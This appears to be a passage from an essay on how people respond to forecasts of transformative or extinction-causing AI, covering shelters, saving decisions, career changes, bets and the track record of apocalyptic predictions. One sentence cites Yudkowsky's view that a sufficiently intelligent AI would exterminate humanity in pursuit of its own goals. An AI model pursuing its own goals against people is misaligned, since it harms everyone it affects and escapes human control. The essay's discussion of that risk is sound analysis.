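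Some people prepare for a disaster they might survive. Price interviewed an AI safety researcher, given the pseudonym Henry, who thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would threaten all of humanity within a few years. Henry planned a shelter against engineered diseases, with a pressurized tent, stacks of air filters and three years of food. He expected to pay less than $10,000, and later turned to buying land in California for something more permanent. The entrepreneur Ulrik Horn sells ready-made shelters of this kind for $39,000 and has taken advance orders.

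Suppose Henry values his family's survival at $5 million. Given his 50% estimate of the chance of disaster, a $10,000 shelter is worth buying if it has more than a 0.4% chance of saving them when disaster comes, since 10,000/(0.5 × 5,000,000) = 0.004. He could also eat the stored food if no disaster came. The shelter is therefore a cheap hedge, even if he greatly overestimates the danger. Buying land commits much more money, though he could sell it.

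### Changing careers and leaving university

Henry has also vowed not to date so that he can concentrate on his work, and he gives a third of his income to AI safety organizations. The vow is harder to undo than the donations, because he cannot get back the years he spends without a partner. According to 不懂经, Holly Elmore, who runs a group campaigning to pause AI development, divorced after disagreements about the risk from AI.

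Changing careers to work on AI safety is the best documented of the large changes. Soares left Google for MIRI in 2014. Gioino reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity this decade. Soares had advised him to consider organizing his coworkers instead, but later said he was glad Coxon ignored the advice.

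Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, compared with the millions who write software. Many of the 1,100 did not give up another career or do not expect a transformation soon. An engineer who moves into the field may take a pay cut but keeps skills that other employers want, so the move is easier to reverse than quitting work altogether.

Some students have left university. Alice Blair, who entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, told Forbes in 2025 that she had been afraid AI would kill her before she could graduate. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Nobody seems to have published a count of such students, and it is impossible to tell from a few interviews whether there are dozens or thousands. Students who go straight into a job in AI lose less than those who simply stop studying,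 because if their forecast is wrong, they will have several years of experience and can often re-enroll.

### People who save harder

Some people are saving more because they fear AI. The LessWrong user who had become more careful with money expected strange times and wanted to be able to "weather the worst of it". Financial Samurai, a personal-finance blog, has published a plan for losing its income to AI. That income had supplemented the blogger's retirement money for more than a decade. The plan begins by estimating how long a job or business will last before AI replaces it, much as an actuary estimates a lifespan.

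People who respond to AI by saving more are probably more common than people who stop saving, because losing a job is a far more familiar fear than extinction. But they are harder to notice, since someone who raises a pension contribution by two percentage points has no reason to tell a reporter, and AI may be only one of several reasons for the change.

### What three futures imply for saving

People who stop saving and people who save more may agree on when transformative AI will arrive but disagree about what happens next. Savings are worthless if AI kills everyone, and nearly worthless if everyone becomes rich, because people will already have most of what they want. But if AI drives wages down while the owners of companies, land and computers earn more, savings may be all a former worker has to live on.

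Suppose a worker would spend $50,000 a year in retirement in an ordinary future. As before, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. The chances below are invented for the example, except that extinction is as likely as Soares thinks it is.

| Future | Chance | Yearly spending | Worth of an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 50% | none | 0 |
| Shared abundance | 15% | $500,000 | 0.1 |
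| Low wages, high returns to capital | 20% | $20,000 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary | 15% | $50,000 | 1 |

Weighted by probability, the values total about 0.67. A dollar saved is therefore worth about two-thirds of what it would be if the ordinary future were certain, so the worker should save somewhat less. But capital earns more in the low-wage future. If the worker's investments grew to twice as much there as in the ordinary future, the total would rise to about 1.17, and the worker should save slightly more than usual despite an even chance of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how likely the low-wage future is, and people who announce that they have stopped saving seldom mention that possibility.

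Economists have mainly studied how such expectations would affect interest rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that expecting either extinction or very fast growth makes people save less and borrow more, which raises real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. It defines transformative AI that goes well as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year.

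The saving rule shows why. Rearranged to give the interest rate at which people are content with their plans, it reads

1 + r = (c₂/c₁)/(β(1 − h)),

where c₂/c₁ is the growth of spending, β the weight on next year's satisfaction and h the annual hazard. With β at 0.97, spending growth of 2% and no hazard, r is about 5%. A hazard of 7% raises it to about 13%, and growth of 30% with no hazard raises it to about 34%. Chow and colleagues also present evidence that higher expected growth has gone with higher real rates, using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries. They suggest watching long-term real rates as a sign of when investors expect transformative AI.

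*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) adds the threat to wages. In its model, AI takes over all human labor at once, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. A household with wealth k controls an amount of AI labor proportional to (k/K)^λ, where K is the average wealth. If λ (lambda) is 0, every household controls the same amount. If λ is 1, a household with twice the average wealth controls twice as much as a household with average wealth, and if λ is 2, it controls four times as much.

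When λ is 0, households expecting rapid growth save less, and for the first 5 to 12 years they run down their wealth. When λ is 1, they initially save about 80% of everything the economy produces. One-year interest rates then start at 10% or 16%, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival the households believe, compared with 3% when λ is 0. Households save this much to get ahead of one another, but nobody gains a larger share because they all do it. Each keeps saving because it would fall behind if it alone stopped.

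Maresca admits that saving 80% is unrealistic. The model also gives every household the same wealth and beliefs and leaves out the possibility of extinction, which would weaken the motive to save. It is still useful for showing that the same forecast of fast growth can lead people to save much less or much more, depending on who they expect to own the AI.

Interest rates may be a poor guide to what people expect. Andrews and Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that long-term American bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. Under the simple theory, yields should have risen if investors had become more confident of explosive growth or more afraid of extinction. A later paper by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes an economy in which AI raises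 growth from 2% to 11%, while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero and the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20% a year. A worker in that economy would need to own shares, since a savings account would earn almost nothing.

Two papers model the economy as a whole. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds that automation lowers people's spending and the stock of capital when few people own the gains and displaced workers retrain badly, and raises both when ownership is broad and productivity gains are large. It places the present economy near the boundary between the two outcomes. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) focuses on how people save different shares of wages and profits. If people save 5% of wages and 30% of profits, a fall in wages from 60% to 40% of national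 income raises total saving from 15% to 20%, although nobody has changed their habits. National saving figures would then be of little use for judging whether people fear AI.

### Elon Musk and the people who answered him

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, made the best-known case for saving less. On a podcast in January 2026, he told listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" and said "It won't matter" (Fortune, 2026). He expects AI and robots to make goods so plentiful that money eventually loses its importance. In October he repeated on X that saving for the distant future is pointless. Pavithran (2026), in *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction*, notes that Musk's January remarks were conditional on his predictions coming true, and that Musk gave no date for when people could stop saving.

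Musk also proposed in April that the federal government pay people a "universal high income" to deal with unemployment caused by AI. His claim about retirement depends on something like this, because even if robots make most goods very cheap, a person with no wages or savings will still need someone to pay for the rest.

Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement quickly drew criticism. Dean Anderson, founder of the New Zealand investment firm Kernel Wealth, called it poor advice and a major risk for most people (RNZ, *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?*, 2026). Schrager is optimistic about AI and invests in it through an index fund, but does not think it can suspend the basic laws of economics (*Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, 2026).

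Varghese (2026), in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, gives the most detailed reply. If AI cuts a household's monthly bills by 100 UAE dirhams but fewer shifts cut its pay by 400, the household is 300 worse off even though the economy is richer. Robots may build apartments more cheaply, but the rent near a particular school still depends on how many homes are there and how many people want them. Someone who works in the Emirates and plans to retire abroad also cannot know which country would pay them a universal income.

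Waiting to see whether Musk's prediction comes true does not work well, because by the time people know what rent and care will cost them, they may have few working years left. If he is right, someone who saved will have lived a little more cheaply before becoming rich, but if he is wrong, someone who did not save may be poor for decades. Saving less makes more sense for a family that badly needs the money today, but that would be true without the forecast.

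### Does inaction show disbelief?

Most people who say that AI may soon kill everyone still go to work and pay their rent. Some critics conclude that they do not mean it. Ball (2026), in *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity*, writes that none of the AI "Doomers" have changed their lives. The economist Bryan Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, says he has never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. Written out in full, the argument is:

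1. These people say that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years.
2. Anyone who believed this would gain by spending their savings and borrowing heavily.
3. People generally do what they believe will benefit them.
4. These people have neither spent their savings nor borrowed heavily.
5. Therefore they do not believe what they say.

Ball's claim that nobody has changed is false, since Soares, Kokotajlo and Henry all have. They may be exceptions, but nobody has figures on how many others have changed. Ball also overstates what many of these people say. The blogger Sean Goedecke writes that AI researchers sincerely believe there is a "reasonable chance" that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, which may mean 10%.

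The weakest step is the assumption that believers would gain by borrowing. Suppose someone who spends $80,000 a year expects the end in four years, and borrows an extra $50,000 a year at 6% interest until then. If the world goes on, repaying the debt takes about $30,000 a year for the following ten years. By the same measure of satisfaction as before, borrowing is worthwhile only if the chance of the end is above about 59%, or about 74% at 12% interest. The extra spending adds less satisfaction than the repayments take away, because a person who already has a good home and enough to eat gains little from spending another $50,000 a year. Someone who puts the chance at 50% would therefore expect to lose by borrowing on these terms.

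People are also unsure of their own estimates. The careful saver on LessWrong, who had lived through the Y2K panic, pointed out that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the 20% chance of having a whole life ahead. Linda, the AIDS patient who ran up her credit cards in 1995, had no such plan and had to deal with the debt when she survived.

Many of those who are most worried want to prevent the outcome, and spending money on pleasure doesn't help them do that. Soares says he does not think extinction is inevitable and does everything he can to stop it. Borrowing an image from a C. S. Lewis essay about the atomic bomb, he says that if the end comes, it should find people lobbying governments. Someone who hopes to persuade politicians also needs a reputation for good judgment, which unpaid debts would damage. Working long hours on an ordinary salary is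 therefore consistent with believing the forecast. These people's lives may look unchanged from outside because they made the change years ago, as Soares did when he left Google.

People also fail to act on beliefs they really hold, as when smokers who know that smoking is harmful keep smoking. In the 1980s, fear of nuclear war reduced Americans' saving far less than their poll answers implied, perhaps because some of them found it hard to plan around that belief.

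Inaction is still some evidence of disbelief. Suppose 80% of sincere believers would keep saving for the reasons above, compared with 98% of people who only claim to believe. An observer who thought someone had a 50% chance of being sincere should lower that to about 45% after learning that the person still pays into a pension. The evidence is stronger if someone claims to be 95% sure of the end within three years, does nothing to prevent it, and has just started saving for a house deposit.

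### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

In January 2017, Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wrote the 2025 book with Soares, that AI whose aims conflict with humanity's would not end the world before January 1, 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, because Yudkowsky could not collect after the world ended. If the world has not ended this way by then, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

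Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth, even if a catastrophe has killed billions. He also wins if someone in control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world. Either man's heirs can take over his side of the bet.

Doubling $100 over thirteen years is a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan called his bet with Yudkowsky primarily a wager that real interest rates would stay below that. If he could otherwise have earned 2%, his $100 would have grown to about $129 instead of $200. Neither sum is any use to him if the world ends, so as long as Yudkowsky pays, the bet beats saving the money unless the end is certain. Caplan does find the worry about AI fanciful, but his taking the bet isn't evidence of that.

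The bet is also weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believes. The economist Scott Sumner commented that it was really just a loan, since a mortgage also goes unpaid if the world ends. If Yudkowsky had savings earning 2%, he could have spent $100 of them and been only $129 poorer in 2030. Someone who is certain of doom and has savings, or can borrow for less than 5.5% above inflation, does better by refusing Caplan's offer, so refusing it is not a sign of insincerity.

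Yudkowsky said the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, and Yudkowsky wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world. Other readers pointed out that $100 was too small to prove anything, and that Caplan also had to trust Yudkowsky to pay.

Nobody else accepted Caplan's terms until 2026, when he paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Colbourn must pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the same date in 2030. The bet is in effect a loan of less than four years, with interest of at least 19% a year above inflation. Colbourn had already made a larger bet in 2024, when an opponent gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI and Colbourn promised to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he is still alive at the end of 2027. He said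 at the time that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, and that he mainly wanted to fund work against the danger and show that he was serious.

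## Whether the record of failed predictions applies to AI

Anyone who had bet against every predicted end of the world would have won every bet. Many people dismiss forecasts about AI for this reason. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Past forecasts of imminent transformation have failed.
2. Forecasts about AI belong to the same reference class, meaning the set of past cases with which to compare a new one.
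3. Therefore forecasts about AI will probably fail too.

*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 Palladium essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, makes the argument about technology alone. After the First World War, writers and statesmen expected new weapons to destroy civilization. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, pollution, exhausted mines, nuclear winter and global warming. None of these has destroyed civilization, and Landau-Taylor concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". In his account, intellectuals showed each time that a disaster was possible in principle, then assumed without good grounds that it would happen soon, and the public lost interest after twenty or thirty years. He accepts that technology may destroy civilization one day, and says people should judge each forecast on its technical merits.

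Other writers compare AI forecasts with religious ones. Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, call the industry's leading voices "a new breed of prophets". Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same six stages in religious prophecies and AI forecasts: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, job losses are the suffering and the engineers who make AI safe are the rescuers. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

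A forecast's resemblance to a prophecy is evidence against it only if false forecasts fit the pattern more often than true ones do. Much of Thelot's pattern also fits the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, when experts warned of danger to a whole population, earthquakes struck, and an evacuation saved most of the people at risk. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay that began as coursework in religious studies, draws a more cautious conclusion than Thelot does. Its author is 95% sure that the religious parallel exists but unsure how much it should lower anyone's confidence in AI forecasts. Levy thinks people's fascination with doom is a reason to trust forecasts of doom somewhat less, but that this reduction should be smaller when experts who know the evidence share the worry.

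The chance of success that the record implies for the next forecast depends on which failures we count. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if n attempts have all failed and we knew nothing about the odds beforehand, the next has a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, which gives a chance of about 1/202, or 0.5%. If we count only five failed alarms about technology (interwar weapons, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, and pollution with resource depletion), the chance is 1/7, or about 14%. Even those five were not fully independent, since Paul Ehrlich helped lead two of the campaigns.

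### Forecasts that came true

The record looks so bad partly because people who use this argument list only the failures. Jewish families who expected life in Germany to become impossible were right, and so were Londoners who expected bombers. Leo Szilard left Berlin with two suitcases in 1933. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London that September, shortly after the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Twelve years later, atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1950 Szilard also popularized the idea of a cobalt bomb that could make the whole earth radioactive, but nobody has built one.

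Lists of failed predictions also include forecasts that few experts made. Levy points out that most scientific papers on climate in the 1970s predicted warming, not the ice age that sceptics often mention. Other warnings, such as those about Y2K, led people to fix the problem. Landau-Taylor counts pollution as a failed apocalypse, but also says that most wealthy countries made industry clean up during the 1970s.

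A defender of the argument can reply that none of the disasters that did happen ended civilization. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization. That war killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War had in the seventeenth century. This is a good reason to doubt that a real danger will be as bad as its most frightening description. However, someone deciding whether to stay in Warsaw in 1939 needed to know only that a terrible war was coming.

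If a forecast of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it, so people living today would see an unbroken record of survival whether past dangers had been large or small. Survival is still some evidence that the dangers were small. A prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the guns were empty, even though he could not have noticed anything if he had died. We can also reject William Miller's forecast without the record of survival, because his method was bad whatever happened on October 22.

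### Progress that outsiders can check

Like the forecasts behind the justified decisions, AI forecasts have a mechanism and signs that outsiders can check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, describes the mechanism. AI models have improved in a regular way as companies trained them with more computing power and data. If AI can take over much of AI research, it may speed up its own improvement. Researchers disagree about whether this would compress years of progress into months or soon run into shortages of chips, data and new ideas.

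AI progress has been fast. FrontierMath is a very hard mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5% on its hardest level, Tier 4, when that level appeared in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3%.

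Sarma and colleagues warn that companies tune their models to well-known tests and that answers can leak into training data. OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and had access to most of the original problems. Leaked answers could inflate the score on one test, but they are less likely to explain the improvement on freelance projects.

If this evidence is twenty times as likely when a transformation is near as when it isn't, someone who started at 0.5%, based on the list of 200 dates, should raise their estimate to about 9%, while someone who started at 14%, based on the five technological alarms, should raise theirs to about 77%. The choice of reference class can therefore matter more than the evidence, and the historical record doesn't show which class is right.

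Kokotajlo and his colleagues have made their forecast unusually easy to check. Their scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described with specific numbers how AI might progress through 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put actual progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Later that year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised this to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, a stage that the scenario placed 24 months away would take 32 months. The group was grading its own work and dropped some older predictions from the comparison, but it admitted clear misses, including that China had not merged its AI projects as predicted.

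These measurements track what AI can do, and nothing similar measures the chance that it will kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI would by default exterminate humanity in pursuit of its own goals, but a high score in mathematics does not show whether he is right. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, has put it at 10% to 20%, but has also said that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

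### Dates for human-level AI that have passed

AI has its own history of failed forecasts, and *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects examples. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to the robots of science fiction within ten or fifteen years. Several carmakers promised self-driving cars for 2020. In the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, high hopes gave way to an "AI winter" in which funding dried up.

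Elon Musk has missed dates more recently. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 (Morris, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, 2024). By January 2026 he was predicting this for the end of 2026 (MITSMR Middle East, *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026*, 2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had expected fully autonomous AIs to join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected AI to be writing 90% of all code by the end of that year. Neither had happened by mid-January 2026, according to *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026).

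Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from older forecasts that had failed. This is a strong reason not to plan around a particular year. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counted 19 surveys on the question since 1972 and found that every survey's overall estimate was later than 2030. So although many bold predictions by individuals have failed, the dates typically given in surveys have not yet arrived.

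Some of the missed forecasts were also closer than others. Simon was wrong by decades. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, came much closer when he said in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, although in 2026 AI still fails on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Mitchell listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved harder to build than people expected. ChatGPT appeared the next year and had 100 million users within two months.

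When forecasters keep postponing an event, as Ehrlich did with his famines, we should trust them less. AI forecasts, however, have generally moved earlier. In the latest large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. Kokotajlo moved his dates later during 2025, from about 2027 to about 2030. His median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

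### Incentives and shared opinions

Many people who forecast transformative AI also sell AI, and the belief that it will soon do most human work helps attract investors. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* says that definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, mainly suit those trying to build it. In a leaked agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

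Researchers at safety charities have a different incentive, because their salaries depend on worried donors. But these incentives can't explain test scores, and not all the forecasts serve the forecasters' interests. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, and Soares could have stayed at Google.

Believers may also influence one another. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI companies and forecasting communities share friends and incentives, so they can all make the same mistake. Religion News Service suggests that end-times talk can make people feel powerful because they are on the side of whoever is capable of such destruction. Charles Laughead found it awkward to stop believing in flying saucers, and someone whose friends and employer all expect transformative AI would find it awkward to stop believing in that.

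Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of extrapolating AI progress gave him nearly the same date. They were based on how much AI speeds up programmers, AI companies' revenue, and the length of tasks AI can complete. Miller's five calculations had also agreed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for all three methods himself and partly deferred to colleagues on at least one of them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The update says unconscious bias may have affected the guesses, though the group tried not to look at the results while making them. The important difference from Miller is that Kokotajlo's hopes don't affect whether revenue and task length follow the projected path.

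### From capable machines to daily life

Even if a forecast of what AI will be able to do is correct, how people will live afterwards remains uncertain. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 as the date for machines better than people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. They answered before most of the progress described above, so both dates may be too late. The 69-year gap still shows that they treated these as very different events, although question wording can also shift answers by a decade or more.

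Electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, because factories had to reorganize around it. Sarma and colleagues describe sceptics who expect regulation, legal liability and the need to build robots to slow AI down too. Others reply that very capable AI could solve many of these problems itself, which electricity could not.

A person making a decision needs to estimate the probability of the specific future in which that decision would turn out well. Suppose someone is 70% sure that AI will surpass human experts within ten years, and thinks that if it does, there is an even chance that money will lose its use. The chance that their savings will become useless for this reason is then 35%, and they could be wrong to stop saving even if they are right about AI.

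### Stopping saving

Someone who stops saving may live past the predicted date, as Daniel Ellsberg and many people with AIDS did. A person in their thirties who stops for a few years can usually catch up if they have not also run up debts.

We can't infer from this history what savings will be worth after AI transforms the economy, because Ellsberg and the AIDS survivors grew older in an economy where money worked as before.

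An employer's contribution makes saving worthwhile even if the worker is much less likely to need the money. Suppose a worker thinks saving a dollar makes sense only if the chance of needing it is at least 60%. If the employer adds another dollar, that threshold falls to roughly 30%. A worker who thinks there is a 35% chance that savings will be useless has a 65% chance of needing them, and should at least save enough to collect the employer's money.

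### Leaving university

Some students could benefit from leaving for a while, but leaving for good is much riskier. Suppose a student has two years left, could earn $50,000 a year without a degree, and would earn $10,000 a year more with one for 45 years. Leaving for good brings in $100,000 over the next two years. If the degree would have kept its value, the student gives up $450,000 in later pay and ends up $350,000 worse off. On average, leaving for good makes the student better off only if the probability that the degree will be worthless is above 350,000/450,000, or about 78%.

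A student who takes two years' leave and then returns loses only two years of the higher pay, or $20,000. If it becomes clear during those two years whether the degree is worth having, the break-even probability falls to 20,000/120,000, or about 17%. Counting tuition would lower both break-even probabilities.

Many Jehovah's Witnesses who put off college before 1975 never went, because their movement kept discouraging it. A student who joins a group that looks down on degrees may find it just as hard to go back. But a degree was worth about as much in the job market in 1976 as in 1969, so the Witnesses' losses don't show what a degree will be worth if AI takes over the work graduates do.

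### Forgoing children

Waiting to have children makes more sense for people who expect AI to transform the world soon than for people worried about climate change, because some AI forecasts can be clearly tested by 2030. A woman who starts waiting at 30 reduces her chance of having children much less if she waits five years than if she waits ten.

The main danger is that the predicted date will move again. Dorothy Martin, Leland Jensen and the leaders of Jehovah's Witnesses all found new explanations or dates. Even a forecaster who follows the evidence, as Kokotajlo tries to, may revise a date several times. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which observations should make them reconsider their plans. A couple could do the same by choosing an age at which they will stop waiting, whatever the latest forecast is.

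Nobody counted how many people who postponed children because of the 1975 prediction or *The Population Bomb* later wanted them and couldn't have them, so we don't know how common that regret is. A couple also can't use the record to decide whether a few good years would make a child's life worth starting, because that depends on what they value.

### Changing career

Moving into AI safety work is easier to defend than the other three choices, because the person usually keeps an income and marketable skills. Y2K programmers did useful work on a real problem even though no catastrophe came. But demand based on a forecast can disappear, as sellers of fallout shelters found, and AI researchers have been through something similar. Mitchell finished a doctorate in 1990, during an AI winter, and was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off job applications.

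Past cases offer little evidence on whether one more person working on AI safety would make a disaster less likely. Programmers could test a Y2K repair by setting the computer's clock to 2000, but there is no agreed test for whether a future AI will be safe. Work on AI safety can also make a disaster more likely. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people who warn most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Landau-Taylor writes that Yudkowsky's predictions of imminent superintelligence helped inspire Altman, Musk and Amodei to found the companies that are now trying to build it.
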